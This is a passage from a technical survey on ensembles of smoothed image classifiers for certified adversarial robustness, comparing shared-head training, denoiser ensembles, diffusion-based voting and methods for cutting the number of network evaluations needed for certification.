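Fang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *On Multi-Head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, built such an ensemble from a 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. The first two of the network's three main blocks form a shared backbone, g. Each of the five heads has its own third block and final layer, 38 layers in all. The base classifier averages the heads' logits:

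f̄(x) = (1/5) · (h¹(g(x)) + … + h⁵(g(x)))

The table shows the cost on one NVIDIA RTX 3060 graphics card.

| | One network | Five heads | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per noisy copy (billions) | 0.256 | 0.594 | 1.280 |
| Certification time per image | 17.3 s | 30.3 s | 91.3 s |
| Training time, Gaussian augmentation | 1.65 h | 6.48 h | 8.25 h |
| Training time, Consistency | 3.26 h | 6.44 h | 16.3 h |

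A network with five heads certifies an image in a third of the time that five separate networks take, and in less time than two would take. It saves much less memory, because the later layers of a ResNet are wider and each head therefore contains about three quarters of the parameters of a full network. In total, the five-headed network has about 80% as many parameters as five separate networks.

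### How the heads learn to differ

Fang and colleagues call their training method SPACTE, short for self-paced circular teaching. It combines an orthogonality penalty with a scheme in which each head sets the weight of each training image for the next head.

The penalty is meant to stop the heads from becoming copies of one another. If hⁱ stands for the list of all the parameters in head i, the penalty is

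Σ ⟨hⁱ, hʲ⟩² / (‖hⁱ‖ · ‖hʲ‖), summed over all pairs of different heads

It is zero when the lists are at right angles, or orthogonal. But heads with orthogonal parameters can still respond similarly to noise. Suppose the backbone produces two features, and noise gives the first a variance of 9 and the second an independent variance of 1. One head has weights (1, 1), so its margin is the sum of the features. The other has weights (1, −1), so its margin is the first feature minus the second. These weights are orthogonal, but each margin has a variance of 10 and their covariance is 8, so their correlation ζ is 0.8. Fang and colleagues do not report the correlation between their trained heads, so it is unclear whether the penalty lowers that correlation.

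Circular teaching works as follows for each batch of training images:

1. Run every head on two noisy copies of each image and average its cross-entropy loss over the two. This average is the head's smoothed loss, ℓ, for that image.
2. Let each head give each image a weight. The weight is 1 if ℓ is at most a threshold λ, and (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 + e^(ℓ−λ)) otherwise.
3. Pass each head's weights on to the next head, and the last head's to the first. Train each head on its own losses, multiplied by the weights it has received.

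Images with a small smoothed loss tend to have large certified radii, so the method treats them as easy and gives less weight to the hard ones. The threshold starts at ln 10 ≈ 2.3, the loss from assigning equal probability to each of ten classes. At that threshold, an image with a smoothed loss of 3.3 gets a weight of 0.30.

The method also weights the heads by their loss on each batch. The head with the lowest loss gets a weight of 1 − ε, and the other four get ε/4 each. Fang and colleagues set ε to 0.8 by default, which gives all five heads a weight of 0.2, so the weighting has no effect at that setting.

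### Do the heads or the training bring the gain?

The next table shows ACR on 500 CIFAR-10 images for three training methods. SmoothMix trains on blends of clean images and their adversarial versions.

| Training | σ | One network | Five heads, without circular teaching | Five heads, SPACTE | Five separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.450 | 0.508 | 0.537 | 0.530 |
| Gaussian | 0.5 | 0.535 | 0.629 | 0.668 | 0.634 |
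| Gaussian | 1.0 | 0.532 | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.601 |
| Consistency | 0.25 | 0.546 | 0.573 | 0.580 | 0.577 |
| Consistency | 0.5 | 0.708 | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.741 |
| Consistency | 1.0 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.830 | 0.809 |
| SmoothMix | 0.25 | 0.545 | 0.588 | 0.589 | 0.585 |
| SmoothMix | 0.5 | 0.728 | 0.750 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| SmoothMix | 1.0 | 0.826 | 0.859 | 0.870 | 0.831 |

SPACTE beats five separate networks in every row, but in four rows the lead is 0.004 or less. Leads this small could be due to chance, since Horváth and colleagues found that ACR had a standard deviation of about 0.002 across ensembles of five smaller networks that differed only in their seeds.

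In seven of the nine rows, the heads account for more than half of SPACTE's gain over a single network. The exceptions are Gaussian augmentation and Consistency at σ = 1.0. With Consistency at that noise level, the heads bring no gain without circular teaching.

The comparison with separate networks mixes the effect of sharing a backbone with the effect of SPACTE's training, which the separate networks did not receive. Fang and colleagues therefore also trained five full networks with SPACTE, using Gaussian augmentation. These reached an ACR of 0.535, 0.673 and 0.675 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, compared with 0.537, 0.668 and 0.656 for five heads. With equal training, sharing the backbone does not reduce ACR at σ = 0.25 and reduces it very little at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1.0, the heads keep 87% of the full networks' gain over a single network.

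This loss is surprisingly small for a design that shares two thirds of the layers. More sharing is expected to bring less benefit, and ACR was indeed generally lower when Fang and colleagues made the heads branch off later, so that each head had only 17% of the layers.

The reason circular teaching helps is less clear. Fang and colleagues credit greater diversity among the heads, but the method also trains on two noisy copies of each image, where ordinary Gaussian augmentation uses one, and changes how much weight each image gets. Both changes could also improve a single network. The experiments do not include a single network trained with two copies and self-paced weights, which would show how much these changes contribute, and they do not test the orthogonality penalty separately.

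Giving less weight to hard images also has a cost that ACR does not reveal. The table shows certified accuracy at σ = 0.5.

| Training | Base classifier | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | One network | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| Gaussian | Five heads, without circular teaching | 68.0% | 49.6% | 30.2% | 13.8% |
| Gaussian | Five heads, SPACTE | 69.8% | 50.8% | 31.2% | 15.2% |
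| Gaussian | Five separate networks | 68.8% | 47.8% | 28.6% | 13.8% |
| SmoothMix | One network | 61.4% | 48.0% | 37.2% | 26.0% |
| SmoothMix | Five heads, without circular teaching | 59.0% | 48.2% | 38.8% | 29.2% |
| SmoothMix | Five heads, SPACTE | 53.4% | 46.8% | 40.0% | 31.2% |
| SmoothMix | Five separate networks | 59.8% | 48.2% | 39.4% | 28.0% |

With Gaussian augmentation, SPACTE performs best at all four radii. With SmoothMix, it has the highest ACR but classifies eight percentage points fewer images correctly than a single network. Most of that drop comes from circular teaching. Sun and colleagues observed that other specialized training methods also do worse on hard images in exchange for doing better on easy ones.

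Fang and colleagues also compared SPACTE with Yang and colleagues' published results for DRT, on 1,000 images. SPACTE had the higher ACR at σ = 0.25 (0.577 against 0.551), but DRT's was slightly higher at σ = 0.5 and clearly higher at σ = 1.0 (0.868 against 0.818). Certification took 12 seconds per image with SPACTE's five heads and 24 seconds with DRT's three networks, on a faster graphics card than before.

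Distillation would train a single network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's average logits on noisy images, and certification would need only the student. If the student copied the ensemble's votes exactly, it would have the same certificates but need the compute of only one network. An imperfect copy's certificates would still be valid, but the radii could be smaller. The results for DRT suggest that a single network can be steady enough, since one DRT member did at least as well as three ordinary networks. SPACTE is not distillation, because its heads exchange weights for the training images and not predictions.

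### Several denoisers in front of one classifier

Members can also share the end of the computation rather than the beginning. In denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman, Mingjie Sun and colleagues introduced in 2020, a denoising network cleans each noisy copy before it is passed to an ordinary classifier, so the classifier needs no training on noisy images. The guarantee covers the denoiser and the classifier together, as a single base classifier.

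Horváth and colleagues placed four denoisers in front of one 110-layer ResNet trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. The denoisers had the same architecture but different training schedules. Each denoiser cleans every noisy copy, the ResNet processes the four cleaned images, and the ensemble averages the resulting logits. The table compares this ensemble with its best single denoiser at σ = 0.25.

| | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
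|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One denoiser | 0.378 | 76.4% | 56.6% | 36.8% | 19.2% |
| Four denoisers | 0.445 | 75.2% | 62.2% | 45.8% | 29.0% |

The relative gain in ACR, nearly 18%, is similar to that of the same group's ensembles of five full networks trained with Gaussian augmentation. This may be because the noise goes through four different networks before reaching the shared part, so the classifier receives four different sets of remaining errors.

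This design saves training and storage but hardly any computation during certification, because the classifier must run four times per noisy copy. The ensemble also does no better than a single ResNet-110 trained with Gaussian augmentation, which has an ACR of 0.450. It is therefore mainly useful for certifying an existing classifier that the user cannot retrain.

### Denoising the same copy many times

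A diffusion model can produce many cleaned images from one noisy copy without additional networks. It is an image generator that learns to turn noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used one as the denoiser in denoised smoothing, but they removed all the noise in one deterministic step, so each noisy copy gives exactly one cleaned image.

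Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, use several steps with fresh randomness in each, so repeated runs on the same noisy copy give different images. For an ideal diffusion model, they prove that the probability of producing an image x from a noisy copy y is proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

where p(x) is how common such an image is in the data. The model thus samples from the plausible originals, favoring those that are both common and close to the noisy copy.

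DensePure processes each noisy copy in three steps:

1. Scale the copy and choose the starting point in the diffusion process so that the model's expected noise matches σ.
2. Run the denoising process 40 times, with ten steps per run and different random seeds.
3. Classify the 40 results and take a majority vote. The winning class counts as one vote in CERTIFY.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues also covers base classifiers that are themselves random, so the certificates remain valid.

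Four separately trained denoisers have different systematic errors, which averaging can partly cancel, whereas repeated runs of one diffusion model have the same systematic errors and differ only in their random seeds. Suppose that for some noisy copy, 60% of the diffusion model's samples show a dog and 40% a cat. A vote over 40 runs gives "dog" about 90% of the time, compared with 60% for a single run. If the original image shows a cat, the vote makes the wrong answer more frequent.

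Xiao and colleagues compared DensePure with one-step denoising, using the same diffusion model and classifier and 500 test images from each data set.

| Data set | Radius | One-step denoising | DensePure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0 | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.25 | 73.8% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.75 | 41.6% | 50.4% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 0 | 64.6% | 67.8% |
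| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 1.0 | 49.2% | 55.6% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 2.0 | 31.0% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 3.0 | 19.0% | 25.8% |

These gains depend on the vote. Using more denoising steps raised certified accuracy with the vote but lowered it without the vote. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the extra randomness makes an image of the wrong class more likely. The vote therefore helps partly by removing randomness that the method itself adds.

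The gains also require far more computation. Forty runs of ten steps require 400 evaluations of the diffusion model for every noisy copy, compared with one for one-step denoising. With the 100,000 copies used for CIFAR-10, the total is 40 million evaluations per image. For ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues used 10,000 copies. They acknowledge that the method is computationally demanding and report that ten runs of two steps, a twentieth of the computation, still give useful certified accuracy.

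### Voting over random weights

A single trained network can also supply any number of members if its weights vary at random. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, add Gaussian noise u to the trained weights w as well as noise v to the input. Their classifier returns

the class c with the largest P(f_(w+u)(x + v) = c), where u and v both have the noise level σ

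Their main result is a generalization bound, which limits the error rate on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified is at most the training error, measured with a safety margin, plus a term for the complexity of the network. The attacker may change each input by less than its own radius:

R = σ · √(−2 ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²))

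An input's prediction is guaranteed to stay the same within the radius if p_A and p_B are valid bounds on that input's vote shares. The generalization bound limits only the average error rate, so the prediction for any particular input may still be wrong. The bound's failure probability δ covers the chance of an unlucky training set, so it cannot replace CERTIFY's α.

This radius is smaller than necessary. The standard formula is also valid here, because it covers random classifiers. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it gives a radius of 1.28σ, compared with 1.01σ for this one.

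The bound limits the noise level σ to values far too low for practical use. The limit depends on the spectral norm of each layer, which is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch an input. For a network with three layers of 100 units, spectral norms of 1, a safety margin of 1 and inputs with a norm of about 10, like MNIST images, σ can be at most about 0.000005. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues instead choose the largest σ that lowers generalization performance by about 2% on MNIST and about 5% on the other data sets.

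The random weights also do not give the usual benefit of an ensemble. Each perturbed network's prediction counts as a separate vote, so p_A is the average of the networks' vote shares. By the convexity argument for averaging after smoothing, ACR under the standard formula cannot exceed the average ACR of the perturbed networks. Averaging the logits of several perturbed networks before each vote could avoid this limit but would multiply the computation again.

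The theory led Jin and colleagues to a training method that penalizes correlations between a network's outputs under noise. This reduces the spectral norms, which improves both the error bound and the certified radius. On four data sets, the method modestly increased the certified radius of their classifier, and it added only 3.3% to the training time of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They state that their results are not comparable with those for standard smoothed classifiers, so the experiments do not show whether random weights are better than fixed ones.

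## Reducing the number of network evaluations

CERTIFY needs about a million network evaluations to certify one image with an ensemble of ten networks. Drawing fewer noisy copies of each input reduces this number, and so does running fewer members on each copy. Both methods can be combined with networks that share layers, such as SPACTE's five heads, which certify an image in a third of the time five separate networks take.

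### Testing one radius in stages

CERTIFY spends the same number of copies on every input because its aim is the largest radius that the votes can justify. Often the user only needs to know whether a prediction is safe up to a particular radius r. Horváth and colleagues note that this is the usual setting for deterministic certification methods, and they developed a procedure for it, called CERTIFYADP:

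1. Fix the radius r and the sizes of s stages, n₁ < n₂ < … < n_s, in advance.
2. Draw 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the guess for the winner, as in CERTIFY.
3. In stage i, draw nᵢ fresh copies and count the votes for the guessed class.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A with failure probability α/s. If it gives a radius of at least r, return the class and stop.
5. Compute an upper confidence bound on p_A with failure probability β/(s − 1). If even this bound gives a radius below r, abstain and stop.
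6. Otherwise go on to the next stage. After the last one, abstain.

Horváth and colleagues mostly use four stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies, with α = β = 0.001.

Each stage adds a chance of issuing a false certificate, so step 4 uses α/s, the Bonferroni correction for s stages. The correction holds even if the stages are not independent, so the procedure could pool the copies from all stages so far instead of restarting the count at each stage. But this would add only 11,100 copies to the 120,000 in the last stage.

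Horváth and colleagues prove three properties of CERTIFYADP:

- The probability of a false certificate is at most α, as with CERTIFY.
- If p_A is high enough to certify the radius r, the probability of abstaining before the last stage is at most β. A wrong abstention costs a certificate but never creates a false one, so β affects only how useful the procedure is.
- With a large enough last stage, CERTIFYADP can certify radii as large as CERTIFY can with n copies.

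The size of the last stage follows from the lower bound for a unanimous vote, which is α^(1/n) in CERTIFY and (α/s)^(1/n_s) in the last stage of CERTIFYADP. The second is at least as high as the first if

n_s ≥ n · (1 + ln s / ln(1/α))

For n = 100,000, s = 4 and α = 0.001, this gives 120,069 copies. Horváth and colleagues use 120,000, which lowers the largest certifiable radius by only about 0.0001σ.

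### A small radius and a large one

For r = σ = 0.25, a certificate requires a p_A of at least Φ(1) = 0.841. The table shows how many votes for the guessed class end the procedure at each stage.

| Copies in the stage | Certify | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 or more (96.0%) | 70 or fewer (70.0%) |
| 1,000 | 881 or more (88.1%) | 800 or fewer (80.0%) |
| 10,000 | 8,540 or more (85.4%) | 8,287 or fewer (82.9%) |
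| 120,000 | About 101,400 or more (84.5%) | Any lower count |

An input with p_A = 0.99 has a 99.7% chance of being certified after the first stage. With p_A = 0.90 the procedure usually needs the second stage, and with p_A = 0.60 it nearly always abstains after the first. Only inputs with p_A very close to 0.841 go through all four stages. Each uses 131,200 copies, 31% more than CERTIFY. The Bonferroni correction makes little difference. It raises the number of votes needed in the first stage from 95 to 96.

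At r = 0.75, with the same noise level, p_A must be at least Φ(3) = 0.99865. A unanimous vote of 100 copies gives a lower bound on p_A of 0.920, or a radius of 0.35, and a unanimous vote of 1,000 gives a radius of 0.60, so the first two stages can only lead to abstention. A certificate at this radius requires at least 6,140 copies, and in the third stage at most two of the 10,000 may vote for another class.

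Horváth and colleagues tested this on 500 CIFAR-10 images with an ensemble of ten ResNet110 networks trained with the Consistency method. At r = 0.25, the first 100 copies were enough to certify 73.6% of the images and abstain on 10.4%, for a total of 84%. (Their table swaps these two labels.) At r = 0.75, the first two stages abstained on 36.2% of the images and certified none, and the third stage certified 51.8%.

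### How much staged sampling saves

On average, the ensemble needed 67 times fewer copies than CERTIFY at r = 0.25 and 5.7 times fewer at r = 0.75. The 67-fold saving depends on very few images. In a second run at r = 0.25, which also used the K-consensus rule described below, the ensemble needed only 55 times fewer copies, mainly because four images instead of three reached the last stage and 25 instead of 21 reached the third. The four images that reached the last stage, 0.8% of the test set, used more than half of all the copies.

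Whether a radius is large depends on its ratio to the noise level. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet50 networks needed 43 times fewer copies for r = 0.5 at σ = 0.25, a ratio of 2. For r = 3.5 at σ = 1.0, a ratio of 3.5, it needed only 3.1 times fewer, because even 10,000 unanimous votes cannot certify a radius above 3.15σ. Every image that could be certified therefore had to go through the last stage, which 24% of the images reached.

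The stages also have to grow quickly. For a single network with Gaussian augmentation at r = 0.25, the usual four stages reduced the number of copies by a factor of 20. Four stages of 30,000, 60,000, 90,000 and 120,000 reduced it by a factor of only 3, since every image then needs at least 30,000 copies. Going straight from 100 to 110,000 copies reduced it by a factor of 3.6, because a quarter of the images were still undecided after 100 copies and most of those would have needed only a few thousand more.

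### Why one radius does not give an ACR

CERTIFYADP establishes only whether an input's certified radius reaches r, but the average certified radius requires the radius itself for every input. The lower bound when CERTIFYADP stops is a poor substitute, because after a first stage of 100 copies it gives a radius of at most 1.41σ, even if the vote is unanimous. An input that CERTIFY would certify at 0.9 might then enter the average as 0.35.

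Running the procedure at several radii gives points on the certified accuracy curve. For the Consistency ensemble at σ = 0.25, Horváth and colleagues report certified accuracies of 70.4%, 60.6% and 52.0% at radii of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The steps under these three points have an area of 0.46, which is a lower bound on the actual ACR of 0.583. The three runs together use about a quarter as many copies as CERTIFY, so they make sense for someone who cares about those radii, but not for measuring ACR.

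### Stopping when the first members agree

The second way to save evaluations is to run fewer members on each noisy copy. K-consensus, also from Horváth and colleagues, ranks the members in advance by their accuracy on noisy images not used in training. For each noisy copy, it runs the best K members first. If they all predict the same class, that class gets the vote and the other members do not run. Otherwise, all k members run and the ensemble averages their logits as usual.

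The rule changes a vote only if the first K members agree on a class other than the one the full average would give. A smaller K makes this more frequent but also saves more evaluations. The table shows results for two Consistency ensembles on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, without staged sampling.

| Ensemble | K | ACR | Copies settled by K members | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ResNet110 | 2 | 0.576 | 85.8% | 3.25-fold |
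| 10 ResNet110 | 3 | 0.581 | 79.7% | 2.29-fold |
| 10 ResNet110 | 5 | 0.583 | 74.2% | 1.59-fold |
| 10 ResNet110 | 10 (all) | 0.583 | – | – |
| 50 ResNet20 | 2 | 0.544 | 87.7% | 6.50-fold |
| 50 ResNet20 | 5 | 0.550 | 76.4% | 2.99-fold |
| 50 ResNet20 | 10 | 0.551 | 69.8% | 2.01-fold |
| 50 ResNet20 | 50 (all) | 0.551 | – | – |

A single ResNet110 has an ACR of 0.546, so K = 2 keeps 81% of the ensemble's gain while cutting the time by more than two thirds. K = 5 causes no measurable loss in ACR.

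For the ensemble of 50, the rule looks less useful when compared with a smaller ensemble. With K = 2, it takes as long as running about 7.7 networks on every copy, because each disagreement requires running all 50. A plain ensemble of three ResNet20 networks reaches the same ACR, 0.544, in less than half the time. A rule that added a few members at a time after a disagreement might do better, but Horváth and colleagues did not test one.

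### Both savings together

K-consensus and staged sampling complement each other. The table gives their combined savings for the ensemble of ten ResNet110 networks with K = 5, compared with running CERTIFY on the full ensemble.

| σ | Radius | Certified accuracy | Reduction in copies | Copies settled by five members | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 70.4% | 55-fold | 39.3% | 67-fold |
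| 0.25 | 0.50 | 60.6% | 18-fold | 57.3% | 25-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 52.0% | 5.7-fold | 87.8% | 10-fold |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 38.6% | 15-fold | 78.3% | 24-fold |
| 0.50 | 1.25 | 32.2% | 8.1-fold | 92.7% | 15-fold |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 26.2% | 6.4-fold | 97.5% | 12-fold |

At large radii, many images go through the later stages, but these have a very high p_A, and the members nearly always agree on them. Five members are then enough for almost every copy, so K-consensus nearly halves the time, which is the most it can save with K = 5. At a radius of 0.25, the images that account for most of the copies have a p_A near 0.841. The members disagree on these more often, so K-consensus saves less.

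Certified accuracy is within 0.4 percentage points of CERTIFY's in every row. At the smallest radius, the time for all 500 images falls from 41 hours to about 37 minutes.

Horváth and colleagues point out that an ensemble certified in this way can be much faster than a single network certified with CERTIFY, which takes 4.1 hours. However, a single network can use staged sampling too. One Consistency network then needs about 7 minutes at a radius of 0.25 and about 46 minutes at a radius of 0.75. At the larger radius, the ensemble of ten takes 4.1 hours even with both procedures, a little over five times as long as the single network.

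### SWEEN's early exit

Liu and colleagues use a similar rule for SWEEN, adapted from one that Hiroshi Inoue published in 2019 for ensembles with equal weights. For each noisy copy, the members run in descending order of weight, and the rule keeps a weighted average of their probabilities. It stops after the first member if that member gives its top class a probability above a threshold T. After that, it stops as soon as the average probability of the leading class exceeds one half by more than

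z · (standard error of the average)

The standard error depends on how much the members evaluated so far differ, and z is set by a significance level that is unrelated to the certificate's failure probability α. The members are not a random sample, so the formula gives only a reasonable guess at whether the remaining ones would change the result.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with their ensemble of six ResNets of different depths.

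| σ | Evaluations per image, all members | With early exit | Members per copy | ACR, all members | ACR with early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 600,600 | 246,981 | 2.5 | 0.560 | 0.547 |
| 0.50 | 600,600 | 349,805 | 3.5 | 0.680 | 0.672 |
| 1.00 | 600,600 | 431,148 | 4.3 | 0.626 | 0.624 |

At σ = 0.25, the rule avoids 59% of the evaluations and keeps 81% of the gain over the best member. At σ = 1.00, it avoids only 28% but keeps 97% of the gain. This is consistent with the rule's design, since members are less confident on noisier images and the rule needs more evaluations before their average is far enough from one half.

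Early exit does better here than using fewer networks. At σ = 0.25, SWEEN with only the three smallest networks runs all three on every copy and has an ACR of 0.520, while early exit reaches 0.547 with an average of 2.5 networks per copy. The comparison is not quite fair because it counts all evaluations equally, and a ResNet-110 needs about six times as many operations as a ResNet-20. Liu and colleagues do not report the time saved.

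Evaluation can also stop early without any risk of changing the vote, once the leading class is ahead of every rival by more than the total weight of the members still to run. This can only happen after members with more than half the total weight have run, so the rule always skips less than half of the weight, and skipping more risks a different vote.

### Why the certificate remains valid

Staged sampling changes only the statistics and keeps the same base classifier. K-consensus and SWEEN's early exit change the base classifier, since some noisy copies get a different vote. But the order of the members, their weights, K and the thresholds are fixed in advance, so each rule always returns the same class for a given noisy copy. It is therefore a function of the noisy input, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any such function.

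The certificate applies only to this altered ensemble, so anyone who certifies with K = 2 must also predict with K = 2. The full ensemble has slightly different votes and might return a different class near a boundary. The ensemble must also apply the stopping rule separately to each noisy copy. Deciding once per image when to stop would break the guarantee in the same way as the per-image weights of Liu, Hoang and colleagues, because an attacker could alter the decision by changing the image.

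### Cascades that choose a member by its certificate

A cascade also tries its members one after another, but it certifies each one separately and returns the first answer certified at the required radius, along with its certificate. If no member has a certificate at that radius, it returns the last member's answer without one. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the cascade's certificate can be false even if every member's certificate is correct.

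Their counterexample needs only two members. Suppose the required radius is 0.5. On image x, member 1 has no certificate and member 2 has one for "cat", so the cascade returns "cat" as certified. On another image x′, at a distance of 0.4 from x, member 1 has a certificate for "dog", so the cascade returns "dog" without evaluating member 2. Member 2 still classifies x′ as a cat, as its certificate guarantees, but the cascade's answer has changed within the radius where it was supposed to be constant.

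Mangal and colleagues also built an attack that exploits this weakness by searching near the original image for a point where a member that disagrees with the current answer has a certificate and no earlier member does. They tested it on cascades for MNIST and CIFAR-10 that another group had trained in 2018. In the worst cases, the attack succeeded on 88% of the images that a cascade had classified correctly and certified, and one cascade with a claimed certified accuracy of 97% was only 11% accurate under attack. In nearly all their experiments, the cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of its best single member.

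These cascades used deterministic certificates rather than randomized smoothing, but the counterexample does not depend on how the members obtain their certificates. A cascade of separately smoothed networks therefore has the same flaw. K-consensus avoids this flaw because it chooses members within each noisy copy, before counting the votes, and a single certificate then covers the whole procedure. Mangal and colleagues likewise distinguish cascades from ensembles that average their members' logits and are certified as one model. They propose weighted voting as a sound alternative for users who can see only each member's answer and certificate.

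### Choosing the number of samples for each input

Several later methods reduce the sampling further or replace it. In 2022, Chen, Li and colleagues introduced input-specific sampling, which sets the number of noisy copies separately for each input. A common version estimates p_A from a small pilot sample, then calculates how many copies are needed to keep the loss in radius below a chosen limit. The high-confidence guarantee still holds if the final count uses fresh copies, because their number is fixed before the count begins. Unlike CERTIFYADP, this approach returns a radius, so it can be used to measure ACR.

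Input-specific sampling reduces the number of evaluations moderately. *RRISE*, a 2026 paper that proposes a faster method, tested a version of input-specific sampling as a baseline on CIFAR-10 with a single network. The baseline used an average of 5,883 copies of each input, with a maximum of 10,000.

In 2024, Václav Voráček proposed using confidence sequences. A Clopper–Pearson bound is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who checks it after every copy and stops when the result is favorable has a risk of error above α. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that are all valid at once with probability 1 − α. One can therefore stop sampling at any time, without fixed stages, and the guarantee still holds.

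Betting is one way to construct such a sequence. A test of whether p_A exceeds 0.841 starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.95/0.841 = 1.13 for each vote for the guessed class and by 0.05/0.159 = 0.32 for each vote against it. If p_A is 0.841 or less, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.001. Reaching 1,000 therefore certifies a radius of σ with α = 0.001. This takes 57 copies if the votes are unanimous, and each vote against adds about ten more. CERTIFYADP needs at least 100 copies for the same decision.

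In *RRISE*, the baseline modelled on Voráček's work stops sampling adaptively but then computes an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound. If that bound uses the same noisy copies that determined when to stop, it no longer has the stated confidence.

Staged sampling, input-specific sampling and confidence sequences need only the base classifier's votes, so they would also work with an ensemble. Horváth and colleagues tested staged sampling on ensembles. The comparisons in *RRISE* and in the paper discussed next apply input-specific sampling and confidence sequences to single networks.

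### Replacing the noisy copies with a formula

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, do without noisy copies altogether. Their method works in four steps:

1. Run the network once on the original image, and compute how its features change with each pixel.
2. Treat the features as a linear function of the noise. The logits then have an approximately Gaussian distribution, whose mean and covariance follow from a formula. The covariance also includes some uncertainty about the weights of the last layer.
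3. Convert this distribution into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The conversion is called the Laplace bridge.
4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound from this count.

Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes far less computation than running a network. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, the method certified an image in 1.4 seconds with a compact network, compared with 691 seconds for ordinary sampling.

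However, the high-confidence guarantee no longer holds, because the bound in the last step covers only the random error of drawing from the Dirichlet distribution. It does not cover the error from treating the network as linear or from replacing one distribution with another, and drawing more lists would not reduce either error. Lin and colleagues prove that the Gaussian and Dirichlet versions are close when the logits vary little, but their result contains an unknown constant, and they do not lower p_A to account for the error.

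Their own results suggest that the error is very large. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

| Method | Trained with noise | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | No | 8.4% | 0.0% | 9.8 |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | No | 85.4% | 75.2% | 0.7 |
| Ordinary sampling | Yes | 63.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 |
| Input-specific sampling | Yes | 61.2% | 20.0% | 6.6 |
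| Confidence sequences | Yes | 63.6% | 22.0% | 1.2 |
| Ensemble | Yes | 68.8% | 29.5% | 9.2 |

A radius of 1.0 at this noise level requires a p_A of at least 0.977. If the network returned the correct class on at least 97.7% of the noisy copies for three quarters of the images, ordinary sampling with 100,000 copies would certify nearly all of those images, but it certifies none. A network trained without noise misclassifies most noisy images, and a linear approximation around the clean image does not capture this. The 75.2% therefore cannot be a certified accuracy of the smoothed classifier.

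Confidence sequences perform best among the methods in this table whose guarantee holds, matching the accuracy of ordinary sampling in about an eighth of the time. Lin and colleagues compare against an ensemble but do not apply their method to one. The ensemble's reported time is puzzling because it is shorter than a single network's time with ordinary sampling.

### Predicting the vote with a second network

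*RRISE* trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image. The training targets come from the base classifier's votes on many noisy copies of each training image. Certifying a new image then takes one evaluation of the surrogate instead of 10,000 evaluations on noisy copies.

Because the surrogate can overestimate p_A, its predictions need a safety allowance. This comes from a calibration set of images that the surrogate was not trained on. For each one, subtract the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the vote share from the surrogate's prediction. The allowance δ is a high quantile of these differences, chosen so that only a fraction γ of new images should exceed it. If q_A is the surrogate's highest probability for a new image, the certified radius is

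σ Φ⁻¹(q_A − δ)

With probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β is the failure probability of the Clopper–Pearson bounds, this radius is no larger than the one p_A would give.

This guarantee is weaker than CERTIFY's, which limits the probability of a false certificate to at most α for every input. The new guarantee holds only on average over images drawn from the same source as the calibration set, and the failures may be concentrated among the difficult images. The main experiments allow a total failure probability of 0.25, so up to a quarter of the images could have a radius that is too large. The sampling methods in the comparison use the same failure probability, which is 250 times the usual 0.001.

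Using the surrogate for predictions as well, as the paper proposes, creates a further problem. Under the certificate, the smoothed classifier's prediction is constant within the radius, but the surrogate is an ordinary network, and its prediction may change there. An attacker could exploit this unless the user runs the smoothed classifier on the noisy copies, which brings back some of the network evaluations.

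The surrogate approximates ordinary sampling accurately. On CIFAR-10 it certified 70.26% of the images at radius zero, compared with 70.88% for sampling with 10,000 copies, and the difference was at most 0.84 points on all four data sets. Because preparing the training targets takes a lot of computation, the method reduces total computation only after about 50,000 to 100,000 certified images, or roughly 200,000 on CIFAR-10 if the alternative is one of the adaptive sampling methods.

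All these experiments used single networks. Ensembles would be a natural application, since one surrogate could learn the combined votes of all the members. Adding members would then no longer slow certification, though the guarantee would still be weaker.

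## What the extra networks buy for their cost

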